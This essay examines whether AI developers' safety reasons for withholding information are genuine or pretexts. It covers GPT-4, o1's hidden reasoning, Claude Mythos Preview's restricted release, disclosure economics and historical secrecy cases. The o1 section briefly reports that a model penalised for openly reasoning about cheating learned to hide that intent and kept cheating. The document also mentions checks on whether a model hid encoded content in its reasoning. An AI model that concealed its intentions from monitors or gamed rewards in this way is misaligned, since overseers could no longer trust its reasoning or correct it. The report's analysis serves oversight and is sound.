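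The safety reason is hard to apply to most of the missing details. Someone who wants GPT-4's help with a crime gains almost nothing from knowing how many parameters it has. The number is useful to someone building a similar model, so publishing it would endanger the public mainly by helping more developers, some of them careless, build powerful systems sooner. That danger could be real, but the same argument applies to anything that helps a competitor, so a developer could use it to justify keeping every trade secret. To make the claim testable, the developer would have to say which other developers it fears and how much time the detail would save them.

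Later events have not supported Sutskever's forecast that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In July 2024 Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model for anyone to download and published the model's size, design and training computation. OpenAI released downloadable models in August 2025, though not its most capable ones. These releases do not show that GPT-4's details would have been harmless in March 2023, when far fewer companies knew how to build such a model.

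Competition, however, remained a reason for secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay its author describes as partly speculative, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers there said the company was reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models.

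### OpenAI's o1 (2024)

OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through a problem in writing before answering. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can run to many pages. OpenAI hid it from users and showed them a summary written by a model. Customers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface still paid for the hidden text. The software developer Simon Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

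In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI listed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the chance to monitor the model's thinking among its reasons for hiding that thinking from users. It admitted that hiding it had disadvantages.

OpenAI's safety reason for hiding the model's chain of thought is monitoring. If the chain of thought reflects how the model really reaches its answer, staff can read it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if OpenAI does not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, since the model might then learn to hide the signs. But without that training, the reasoning may include things that a company would not want its customers to read. OpenAI therefore skips the training and hides the reasoning from users.

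Later evidence supports the middle step of that argument. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for thinking openly about cheating, it learned to conceal the intention and often went on cheating. The last step is weaker, because it gives OpenAI a reason to hide raw reasoning from ordinary users but not from safety researchers who agree to keep it confidential. OpenAI also published several raw chains as examples in the same announcement, so it did not treat all of them as dangerous.

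OpenAI did not explain the competitive advantage, but most likely hiding o1's reasoning would keep rivals from training their own models on it. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose chain of thought users could read, and substantially improved several smaller models by training them on text that R1 had helped to produce. A competitor with o1's full reasoning could presumably have done something similar. The release also showed that a developer could offer a reasoning model to the public without hiding the reasoning, though DeepSeek may have cared less about the risks or about protecting its lead.

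In 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still generally give users summaries of their models' reasoning, while anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can read all of it. Developers also report on hidden reasoning in their system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, describes how the company checked whether the model was hiding encoded content in its reasoning. Readers get only conclusions about the reasoning and have to trust the developer's selection of evidence.

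### Claude Mythos Preview (2026)

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not offer it to the public. It published a system card of more than 240 pages, so the main thing it withheld was access to the model.

Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's skill at cybersecurity. In tests, the model had found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, including zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. That ability can help defenders repair software as well as help attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore gave selected organisations access on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity.

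A footnote in the system card states that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction. This may count in Anthropic's favour, because the company gave up general sales that its own rules would have allowed. It also means no published threshold triggered the decision, so outsiders could not check whether the model had crossed one.

Critics suspected that Anthropic was marketing the model by calling it too dangerous to release, or that it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who would want it. Anthropic's terms lend some support to both suspicions. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, which describes the restricted programme, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 further organisations had access. Participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) fed into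 the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote. Anthropic was therefore demonstrating an expensive product to some of the world's largest buyers of software, and the small number of users limited the computing power it needed.

But Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits would cost it less than their face value, and free trials are a normal way to win customers, so they are only modest evidence of public spirit. Restricting use to cybersecurity work is better evidence, because a company that was merely short of computing power could have sold what it had to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic turned away profitable uses, which fits its stated reason, though it could also have been short of computing power.

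The marketing charge is harder to answer from the system card, even though the card describes rare but serious reckless actions by the model and problems that Anthropic found in its own safety processes after staff had begun using the model. A company trying only to reassure its customers would have left these out, but one trying to impress them might have included them, because a model that seems frightening also seems powerful.

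Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction sounded necessary to him. His opinion lends the company's account a little support because he has no obvious stake in defending Anthropic, but he was judging that account without having tested the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview itself. That April it reported that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network from start to finish, though it failed in many attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. It does show that the danger was more than a marketing claim, because the institute did not have to rely on Anthropic's results and had no model to sell. The tests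 could not show whether Anthropic would have released the model if it had owned more computers.

Anthropic later offered newer models to the public with the riskiest uses blocked. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, reports that Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, is the same model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1. The public version refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models. This is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic had been concerned about cyberattacks and now had safeguards it trusted. But the guide also lists prices 60 percent below Mythos Preview's. A model that is cheaper to run is easier to offer widely, so the later release also fits the computing-shortage theory.

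### What these decisions can prove about motive

OpenAI made its decision to withhold o1's raw chain of thought easier to criticise by admitting that competitive advantage was one of its reasons. A reader could accept the case for monitoring and still ask why outside researchers couldn't see the text. If OpenAI had mentioned only safety, the same question would have sounded like a request to make the model less safe. The GPT-4 report was less useful because it gave both reasons without connecting either to a particular withheld detail. Regulators should therefore want developers to tie their reasons to specific withheld items. They should not treat an admitted commercial motive as proof that the danger is false, because developers will then learn to leave that motive out.

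Mythos Preview is the clearest example of why we need separate evidence for whether a model is dangerous and why its developer restricted it. Independent testers can establish that a model is dangerous, but their results don't show whether the company restricted it for safety or to save computing power. The price list shows that Anthropic stood to gain from the programme, but it has no bearing on whether the model can break into a network.

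A later release does not prove that the original safety claim was false. Suppose a company finds a flaw in a browser and keeps it secret for three months while the browser's maker fixes it. Publishing the details is nearly harmless after the fix, even though it would have been dangerous in the first month. OpenAI could similarly argue that by November others had copied GPT-2 and researchers had begun to build detectors.

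A developer can give this explanation for any reversal, including one it made because a product was ready to sell. The explanation is more convincing if the developer said beforehand what would change its mind. Solaiman and colleagues did some of this in 2019, when they wrote that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of OpenAI's releases, but they did not say how much misuse would stop the next one. If a developer sets such a condition, then releases the model without meeting it and opens sales the same week, outsiders have good reason to suspect pretext.

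## What a reader can infer from a redaction alone

Outsiders could assess GPT-2 and Mythos Preview because other people copied the first and tested the second. Someone reading a newly redacted risk report usually has only a black bar and a stated reason. Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1981, in which a buyer must decide what to conclude when a seller who knows the truth keeps quiet. They found that silence is usually a bad sign, but that a seller with something to hide can pass for one with a good reason to stay quiet. For redactions, the same mathematics implies that the rarer genuine hazards are, the larger the share of hazard claims that are pretexts.

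### Why silence looks bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said so. If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. By the same logic, if a developer reports that its filter missed "fewer than 100" of 400 harmful requests, a reader should guess that it missed nearly 100.

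Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows how inferences from silence force information out. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only those with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will assume that the silent students average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their average, which lowers the average of the remaining silent students to 2.45, so more of them disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until practically everyone has disclosed.

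Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, and one of its examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision-maker does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that any information the other side withholds is very unfavourable. This works only if disclosure costs nothing and readers can both check what the firm discloses and detect when it is withholding something. A redaction meets the last condition better than most omissions do, because readers can see that the developer removed something.

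Under Grossman's conditions, governments don't need laws that force sellers to disclose, because a law against lying is enough. If those conditions held for AI developers, SB 53's duty to publish would be unnecessary and nobody would redact a harmless passage.

### What stops the unravelling

Disclosure can hurt a company, most obviously when it helps competitors. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* describes a 1983 model by Verrecchia in which a company that discloses loses a fixed amount of value. Suppose test results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher results better, and publishing one loses the developer 0.1 on the same scale. The developer will then withhold every result below 0.2. Readers know this, so they value a withheld result at 0.1, the average of everything below 0.2. A developer with a result of exactly 0.2 also ends up with 0.1 after publishing, so it does equally well either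 way. In this example the cut-off is always twice the loss, and if the loss reaches 0.5, nobody publishes anything.

Even an honest trade-secret redaction is therefore bad news in Verrecchia's model, because a developer with an excellent result would publish it despite the cost. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) reports Verrecchia's later finding that the cut-off for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, since hiding precise information does the company more harm. By that reasoning, a developer would find it harder to withhold the results of a large, careful test than those of a rough trial.

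But as Smith notes, the assumption that publishing has a fixed cost is questionable. The better a filter works, the more a competitor gains from learning how the developer built it, so publishing the best results may cost the developer the most. Smith cites a 1990 paper by Wagenhofer in which a company sometimes discloses only middling values. A redaction labelled as a trade secret could therefore hide the developer's best results.

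Milgrom found another obstacle in the case of a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A developer that only has to publish a summary can likewise report its most favourable facts and omit the others for lack of space, without leaving a visible redaction.

A legitimate excuse for silence is the obstacle that matters most for hazard claims. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change their company's future earnings. One of his explanations, in Smith's account, is that some managers have nothing to report and can't prove it. Investors can't distinguish them from managers who are hiding bad news, so they treat both groups as slightly below average, which is better than the second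 group deserves. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. If a test shows that the product is poor, he keeps quiet and lets buyers think the test may have been inconclusive.

A developer that has blacked out a paragraph can claim that the paragraph is dangerous, though it can hardly claim to have no information. Smith points out that Dye's model also covers managers who have information but can't credibly convey it. A developer with a truly hazardous passage is in roughly that position, because it can't show the public the danger without publishing the passage.

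### A worked example

Suppose every passage in a set of system cards reports a test result between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A share *h* of the passages contain hazardous information, and their results have the same distribution as the rest. Developers always withhold these passages. A developer withholds a harmless passage only if the result would make it look worse than a redaction would, and it then falsely writes "withheld for public safety". Readers know *h* and how developers behave, but they can't tell which redactions hide a real hazard.

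Let *t* be the average result that readers assume lies behind a black bar. Developers then withhold every harmless passage with a result below *t*. The redactions consist of two groups:

- hazardous passages, which make up a share *h* of all passages and have an average result of 1/2;
- harmless passages with results below *t*, which make up a share (1 − *h*)*t* and have an average result of *t*/2.

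Readers' assumption is correct only if *t* equals the average over both groups:

*t* = [*h*/2 + (1 − *h*)*t*²/2] / [*h* + (1 − *h*)*t*]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *h*)*t*² + 2*ht* − *h* = 0, and the positive solution is the cut-off:

*t* = √*h* / (1 + √*h*)

Developers redact a share *h* + (1 − *h*)*t* of all passages, which simplifies to √*h* because 1 − *h* = (1 − √*h*)(1 + √*h*). Subtracting the hazardous passages leaves √*h* − *h* as pretexts, so pretexts make up **1 − √*h*** of all redactions.

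If 25 of 100 passages are hazardous and the cut-off is 1/3, developers redact those 25 and also the third of the 75 harmless passages that fall below the cut-off, which is another 25. They therefore redact half of all passages, and half of those redactions are pretexts. The hazardous passages average 1/2 and the pretextual ones 1/6, so all the redacted passages together average 1/3, as readers assumed.

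| Hazardous passages per 100 | Cut-off | Redactions per 100 | Pretexts per 100 | Pretexts as a share of redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 0.33 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.44 | 80 | 16 | 20% |

When the number of hazardous passages falls from 25 to 4, readers become more suspicious of redactions and developers make fewer false hazard claims. But false claims fall only from 25 to 16, so the number of false claims per honest redaction rises from one to four. False claims persist because a developer with a terrible result gains from hiding it as long as readers assume something less bad than the truth. The excuse disappears only when there are no hazards at all, and the unravelling is then complete.

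Some honest redactions are mixed-motive, meaning that they also suit the developer. When 25 passages in 100 are hazardous, about eight of those 25 have results below the cut-off, so the developer would have wanted to hide them anyway. The other 17 have results averaging 2/3, but readers value them at 1/3 because they can't distinguish them from other redactions, including those other developers make on a pretext. Honest developers therefore have a reason to want some way of proving a hazard claim.

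### Changing the assumptions

Assuming an even spread of results is convenient but not very important. Smith's general equation also works for a bell curve, where middling results are more common than extreme ones. With a bell curve, pretexts make up about 47 percent of redactions when a quarter of passages are hazardous, and about 72 percent when 4 percent are. Smith also shows that making every result better, or spreading the results more widely, doesn't change how often companies disclose, because readers adjust what they expect.

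Real readers don't know *h*, the share of passages that are hazardous, and this matters much more. Suppose they believe that 25 passages in 100 are hazardous when only four are. They assume that a redaction hides a result of about 1/3, so developers benefit from redacting anything worse. Of the 36 resulting redactions, 32 (89 percent) are pretexts. If readers instead accept every hazard claim and assume that redacted results are average, the share of pretexts rises to 92 percent. A developer with bad results therefore benefits when the public overestimates how much of its work is too dangerous to publish.

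Readers can't reliably work out the share of pretexts from how much a developer redacts. In the example, the redaction rate is √*h*, so a rate of 20 percent seems to imply that 80 percent of the redactions are pretexts. But if a developer that never makes false claims redacts only its four truly hazardous passages, the same formula gives a pretext share of 96 percent when the right answer is zero. Readers need an estimate of *h* from somewhere else, such as specialists who have read similar passages in full.

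Suppose that besides the four hazardous passages, developers sincerely but wrongly believe that another five are dangerous. They now withhold nine passages whatever the results, so *h* is in effect 0.09. They make 30 redactions, of which 21 are pretexts. The pretextual share has fallen from 80 to 70 percent, but the public has lost more harmless text than before, partly because the over-cautious developers gave the others more cover.

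The example also treats hazards and bad results as unrelated, which is probably wrong for AI. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the result reflects badly on the safeguards, and the details of the tester's method are also dangerous. If hazardous passages have an average result of *m* instead of 1/2, while harmless results stay evenly spread, developers redact a share √(*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*) of passages. With *m* set to 0.2 for illustration, pretexts fall from 50 to 33 percent of redactions when 25 percent of passages are hazardous, and from 80 to 69 percent when 4 percent are.

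If hazards and bad results go together, a reader should be less suspicious of the developer's motive and more worried about its model. Readers then expect redacted results to be worse, so a developer has less reason to hide a mediocre one. With 25 hazardous passages, the average redacted result drops from 0.33 to 0.16. A reader who considered only whether the hazard claim was sincere would miss this drop.

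Competition, by contrast, raises the share of false hazard labels. If a developer also loses 0.1 by publishing because it helps rivals, as in the illustration of Verrecchia's model, and it labels every redaction a hazard, the share of false labels rises from 50 to 57 percent when 25 passages are hazardous. Honestly labeling the passages withheld for competitive reasons as trade secrets would remove them from the redactions labeled as hazards.

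Grossman assumed that the seller and buyer never deal with each other again, to make the case for concealment as strong as possible. AI developers publish repeatedly, so they benefit from a reputation for candour. Companies do volunteer bad news, and Smith cites research from 2020 finding that models like these can't explain how often managers forecast it. He suggests reputation and fear of lawsuits as reasons. Anthropic's description of reckless behaviour in the Mythos Preview system card may be an example.

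Honesty by some developers helps only modestly if readers can't tell which developers are honest. Suppose four passages in 100 are hazardous, and half the harmless ones belong to developers that never make a false claim. The share of redactions that are pretexts then falls only from 80 to 72 percent, because readers become more trusting and the less scrupulous developers respond by hiding results up to 0.22 instead of 0.17. Outside review, such as by the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, avoids this problem because it lets an honest developer show that its claims are true. Penalties for false claims would also reduce the number of pretexts.

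The economists also assume that whatever a company publishes is true. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, acknowledged that this "deserves some comment", because many other studies assume that announcements are not credible on their own. Readers of a system card can rarely rerun its tests, so a developer could publish a false number instead of redacting the true one. But falsifying a toxin filter's miss rate would clearly fall under California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, while mislabeling a redaction might not. A developer with good legal advice would therefore probably redact a bad result rather than falsify it.

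### Where a suspicion is justified, and how far it goes

The calculation is most useful when a reader knows what kind of material is missing, because *h* differs enormously between subjects. Suppose 81 percent of passages describing working attacks on a filter are too dangerous to publish, but only 1 percent of passages on training costs are. The formula gives a pretextual share of 10 percent for the first kind and 90 percent for the second. These inputs are guesses, but even rough ones show which redaction deserves more scrutiny. This is a practical reason to enforce California's requirement that developers describe the character of a redaction as well as its justification. If a notice says only "public safety", readers have to treat attack methods and training costs alike.

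If readers adopted Milgrom's extreme scepticism and assumed the worst about every redaction, this would eliminate pretext in the example, since disclosing any harmless result, however poor, would look at least as good as redacting it. But a developer with an excellent result in a dangerous passage would look as if it had failed completely. The developer can't respond by publishing the passage, because the example assumes that developers never publish hazards. A real company about to launch a product might decide that the passage was less dangerous than it had thought and publish it.

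Suspicion about a particular redaction can grow if the developer lifts it soon after bad news arrives from another source. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn bad news from someone other than managers. If managers then release information showing that things are better than investors feared, they reveal that they had been withholding it. Suppose a developer hides a result of 0.25, where higher is better, while readers assume 0.33, and an outside tester's report then leads them to expect 0.1. The developer can now improve its standing by publishing. If it lifts the redaction that week, and nothing has happened to make the passage safer, danger was probably not the real reason for withholding it.

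Without further evidence, a reader can't tell whether any one redaction is a pretext. Even if a regulator knew that 80 percent of hazard claims were pretexts, accusing 20 developers of lying on that basis alone would mean wrongly accusing about four of them. The regulator would be justified in asking all 20 for a fuller explanation, starting with those whose missing material seems least likely to be dangerous.

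## When governments and companies used security secrecy to hide other things

Governments have withheld documents on security grounds for far longer than AI developers have, and some of those documents later became public. Outsiders could then compare the stated danger with the text, which readers of a redacted system card can't do. In one case, a chief executive admitted to Congress that his company had sought a security label partly to avoid a public argument. The other cases are harder to judge, usually because the text was embarrassing as well as somewhat sensitive.

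### The B-29 accident report

On 6 October 1948 an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. Appeals judge Aldisert (2005) recounted the lawsuit in *Herring v. United States of America*.

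The Air Force changed its reasons for withholding the report as the case went on. It first relied on a general statute about departments' control of their own records. After the trial judge rejected that, the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that handing over the report would seriously hamper national security, "flying safety" and the development of secret equipment. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members about anything that was not classified.

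The trial judge wanted to read the report to see whether the claim was justified. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as established and awarded damages. In 1953 the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment and upheld the claim of privilege, without reading the report either. The widows then settled for 75 percent of the original award. The case, *United States v. Reynolds*, became the leading American precedent on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security.

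In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident files, and she ordered the one on the Waycross crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the families found that errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew had caused the crash, that the secret project had nothing to do with it, and that the report mentioned secret equipment on board but gave no details. Critics concluded that the Air Force had used secrecy to hide negligence. ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* expresses their view, describing a report that "turned out to carry no secrets".

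The families sued to reopen the settlement, arguing that the Air Force had defrauded the court, but they lost. Aldisert required proof that an officer of the court had committed an intentional fraud, aimed at the court itself, and that it had deceived the court. Because the alleged fraud consisted of false sworn statements, the families also had to show that those statements had no truthful interpretation. In his claim, the Secretary had warned against disclosing the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took "its" to mean the secret equipment. Aldisert thought it more naturally meant the bomber, and he pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. On that reading, the statement could be true, because a report on why a B-29 caught fire contains information about how a B-29 works.

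In a footnote he listed some of what the report revealed about the mission, such as the squadron in charge and the project's need for an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. He did not decide whether these details were sensitive. But he thought a court would owe the government some deference on that question, since it is nearly impossible to know fifty years later which small facts a Soviet spy would have wanted.

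I find the evidence divided on whether security was the Air Force's real reason, and the ruling doesn't settle the question. It establishes only that the sworn statements were not provably false, and the court dismissed the case before the families could demand internal papers or question anyone.

The Air Force offered to let the widows' lawyers question the crew, who knew what had gone wrong, and this is evidence that its secrecy claim was not a pretext. It also mentioned flying safety, which suggests that it might have withheld any accident report, whatever its findings about blame. But the details in Aldisert's footnote take up a few phrases, which the Air Force could have blacked out before releasing the rest, and it refused to let a judge read the report in private.

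### Bayer's use of a security label

Bayer CropScience ran a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, that stored methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. On 28 August 2008, a tank at the plant exploded and killed two workers. Another tank, about 80 feet away, could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of MIC. It did not leak, but the chairman of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing thought that a disaster on the scale of Bhopal might have followed if the wreckage had flown in a different direction (*Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion*, 2012).

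The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents and publishes its findings, examined the explosion. On 15 January 2009 its investigators asked Bayer's staff how much MIC the plant held, how the company protected it and what alternatives existed. Bayer then invoked the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which covered the plant because it stood on a river. The act requires companies to protect "sensitive security information", which is unclassified but could help someone attack a port, a ship or a waterfront factory.

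Some managers at first thought the act would let them refuse the board's wider questions about MIC. They met a local Coast Guard commander, who could not confirm that details of the plant's processes and stocks were security sensitive. Bayer CropScience then wrote to him that it wanted to take the matter to his headquarters and get a "positive determination" that the details were. About a week later, the company concluded that it could not withhold the information from the board, but that the act might stop the board from discussing it in public.

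The board cancelled a public meeting planned for 19 March while it evaluated Bayer's claim, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident* reported. *Rockefeller Introduces Bill To Outlaw Bayer Chem-Secrecy Ruse* (2009), from SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, accused Bayer of trying to stop the meeting. Bayer denied asking for a cancellation, and a board official publicly agreed that it had not.

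Bayer's chief executive, William B. Buckner, explained to Congress in April 2009 why the company had sought the label. In *Statement of William B. Buckner*, he listed "legitimate security concerns" first, then admitted that the company had also wanted to limit bad publicity and to avoid public pressure to store less MIC or stop making it. He conceded that the company had sought the label partly out of "a desire to prevent that public debate from occurring in the first place".

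Buckner made this admission in his written statement. At the hearing he mentioned only "various reasons", and a congressman read the fuller version back to him. By then the committee had reviewed more than 200,000 pages from Bayer and several agencies, including an internal Bayer document of 13 January that gave a single reason for seeking confidentiality, the fear that the board would recommend reducing or eliminating MIC storage. Buckner agreed that the document existed. When the chairman put it to him that the company had shown no real concern about national security before then, he answered, "Not before that time, because we didn't really understand it." The document and his answer are unusually strong evidence of pretext, because they show that Bayer decided what it wanted to keep quiet before it found a security reason for doing so.

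Even so, some of the hazard was real, because a terrorist could use information about where a factory keeps its most poisonous chemical and which pipes lead to it. Buckner also argued that the act would have prevented Bayer from fully describing its protective measures in a public debate, and so from defending itself properly. An AI developer accused of having a weak filter could make a similar complaint. But Bayer had already described those measures to the board, the Coast Guard and the committee's staff, and any of them could have said publicly whether they were convinced.

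### Who applied the label, and who checked it

Bayer applied the label to its own documents. Rear Admiral James Watson of the Coast Guard told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that a company marks any of its information that fits one of 16 categories in the regulations. Other agencies normally assume the marking is correct, although they can challenge it. The board's chairman, John Bresland, said about 2,000 documents still carried Bayer's stamp. The Washington Times (2009) gave the figure as pages instead of documents. Watson said the Coast Guard had reviewed none of the documents.

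The company's standards seem to have been loose. Buckner said outside lawyers had found that only 12 percent of the documents sent to them qualified, but Bresland held up a list of the documents Bayer had supplied, and every page of the list itself was marked sensitive. In February one of Bayer's outside lawyers had emailed the federal workplace-safety agency, telling it to be "liberal" in its own review and to strike out references to any equipment, piping or document involving MIC or chlorine. Watson read the email at the hearing and, on a quick look, could see no connection between the instruction and transportation security.

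A company that failed to mark sensitive information faced a civil penalty, but Watson, when asked, did not know of any penalty for marking too much. Even a doubtful label made people outside Bayer hesitate. Bresland said that he and his investigators could have lost their jobs if they had disclosed something that turned out to be protected.

The board held its public meeting on 23 April, after the Coast Guard had gone through its presentation. Its investigation found that workers had bypassed a safety interlock, a device meant to stop them from adding a highly reactive chemical too early. ISHN, a trade magazine on industrial safety, reported that they had done this before with managers' knowledge. Bayer would have had good reason to dislike that finding, but it would have been of little use to an attacker. (Bayer also kept emergency services poorly informed on the night of the explosion.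 That had nothing to do with the label, which the company first considered months later.)

Congress changed the law within the year. According to a U.S. Senate committee report, a bill to limit the label became section 561 of an appropriations act signed on 28 October 2009. The section bars anyone from using the label to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to withhold information that does not need protection for transportation security. The Congressional Budget Office, quoted in the report, expected no effect on the federal budget because agencies already followed the same standards. The amendment made the rule clearer but added no penalty for companies that break it.

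### A uranium spill and an airport security agency

In March 2006, about 35 litres of a solution containing highly enriched uranium leaked at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, which makes fuel for the US Navy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later concluded that the solution could have collected in a shape that started an uncontrolled chain reaction, possibly killing a worker. The public learned of the spill only in 2007, when the commission included it in an annual report to Congress on serious incidents.

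The stated reason for secrecy was the plant's work for the Navy. Since 2004 the commission had marked its documents about the plant "Official Use Only" and kept them out of its public library. It adopted this policy well before the spill, so hiding the spill can't have been the original purpose. But the policy was too broad. It covered safety problems along with military details, and no one needed to lie about a particular document to keep the people of Erwin from learning of an enforcement order on which they would normally have had the right to request a hearing. After members of Congress objected in 2007, the commission published the order and began returning documents to its library.

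The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, uses the same "sensitive security information" label that Bayer did. In May 2014, staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform reported that TSA officials had improperly applied the label to some information to keep it from the public, and had released other information against the advice of the agency's own office for deciding what was sensitive. If the leadership could overrule its specialists in both directions, readers could infer little about the danger from the label. An AI developer could have the same problem if its press office can overrule the safety researchers who decide which passages are hazardous.

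### How common overclassification is

Overclassification means marking government information secret when the rules don't justify it, or at a higher level than they justify. In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the US government classified far too much. It described secrecy as a form of regulation and proposed that Congress set the classification rules by law, which Congress has not done. Its report cited an estimate by Rodney McDaniel, a former senior official on President Reagan's National Security Council, that only about 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets.

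At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defence, estimated that about half of classified material was overclassified. William Leonard, who ran the government's Information Security Oversight Office, thought the share was somewhat higher. Thomas Kean, who had chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

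These people had seen a great deal of secret material, and Haave's department had nothing to gain from her answer, but none of them had counted a random sample. They also measured different things, so an average of their figures would not mean much. Leonard included information that met the formal criteria for classification but that he thought officials should have left unclassified. Kean was reading about an attack after it had happened, when some of the old secrets no longer mattered.

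Leonard's office produced firmer evidence in 2006, after agencies had removed at least 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives. His staff reviewed a sample of 1,353 and found that about 24 percent clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12 percent were questionable. That error rate is high, but well below the officials' estimates. The sample was unusual, though, because every record in it had once been public.

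None of these figures shows how often officials used secrecy as a pretext. An official who classifies a harmless memo might be hiding a blunder, but he might also be nervous or copying the marking from an earlier document. Erwin Griswold, who as solicitor general had argued for the government against publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971, wrote in 1989 that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. He was well placed to judge, but this is his opinion rather than a measurement.

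### What the appeals panel's reversals can prove

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals from people who have asked an agency to declassify a document and been refused. Its members are senior officials from departments that handle secrets, and they can read the full text. Over roughly its first two decades, the panel released at least part of the withheld text in about two-thirds of the documents it ruled on.

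A two-thirds reversal rate on appeal does not mean that two-thirds of all classified documents should be public, because requesters can often guess which refusals are weak and appeal those. Suppose agencies withhold 1,000 documents and 100 of those decisions are wrong. If requesters appeal 40 of the 100 wrong decisions and 20 of the 900 right ones, a panel that never makes a mistake will reverse 40 of 60 decisions, or two-thirds, even though the agencies were wrong only a tenth of the time.

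Selection can also lower the figure. Agencies may give up their weakest cases before an appeal reaches the panel, and nobody appeals over a document they have never heard of. A reversal may also mean only that a secret has aged. The panel could release a memo in 2005 that an agency was right to classify in 1975. The two-thirds also includes partial releases, where the panel may have kept the most important lines secret.

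The panel does show that specialists who read the same text often disagree about how dangerous it is, even when they all work for the same government and have nothing to sell. A regulator that let an independent reader examine AI developers' redactions should therefore expect many disagreements and not treat each one as a sign of bad faith. It would also learn more from checking a random sample of redactions than from waiting for complaints.

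### The rule against hiding embarrassment

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, governs how US officials classify information. Section 1.7 forbids them to classify anything, or keep it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- prevent or delay the release of information that national security does not require them to protect.

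Congress had used almost the same list two months earlier to limit the label that Bayer used, and President Nixon's 1972 order contained a similar ban. Obama's order still governed classification in 2025. Any president can replace it, as several have done with their predecessors' orders, so anyone relying on section 1.7 should check that it is current.

The ban is hard to enforce because the words "in order to" make a violation depend on the official's purpose, and officials rarely write down that they are hiding a mistake. If releasing the information would also damage national security, the official can point to that damage, and American courts have generally let agencies withhold embarrassing information that independently qualifies as secret. Section 1.7 therefore does little about mixed motives. In *Reynolds*, for instance, the Air Force could have complied by showing that the squadron's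 name and the plane's altitude were sensitive, even if it was also glad to keep the rest of the report hidden.

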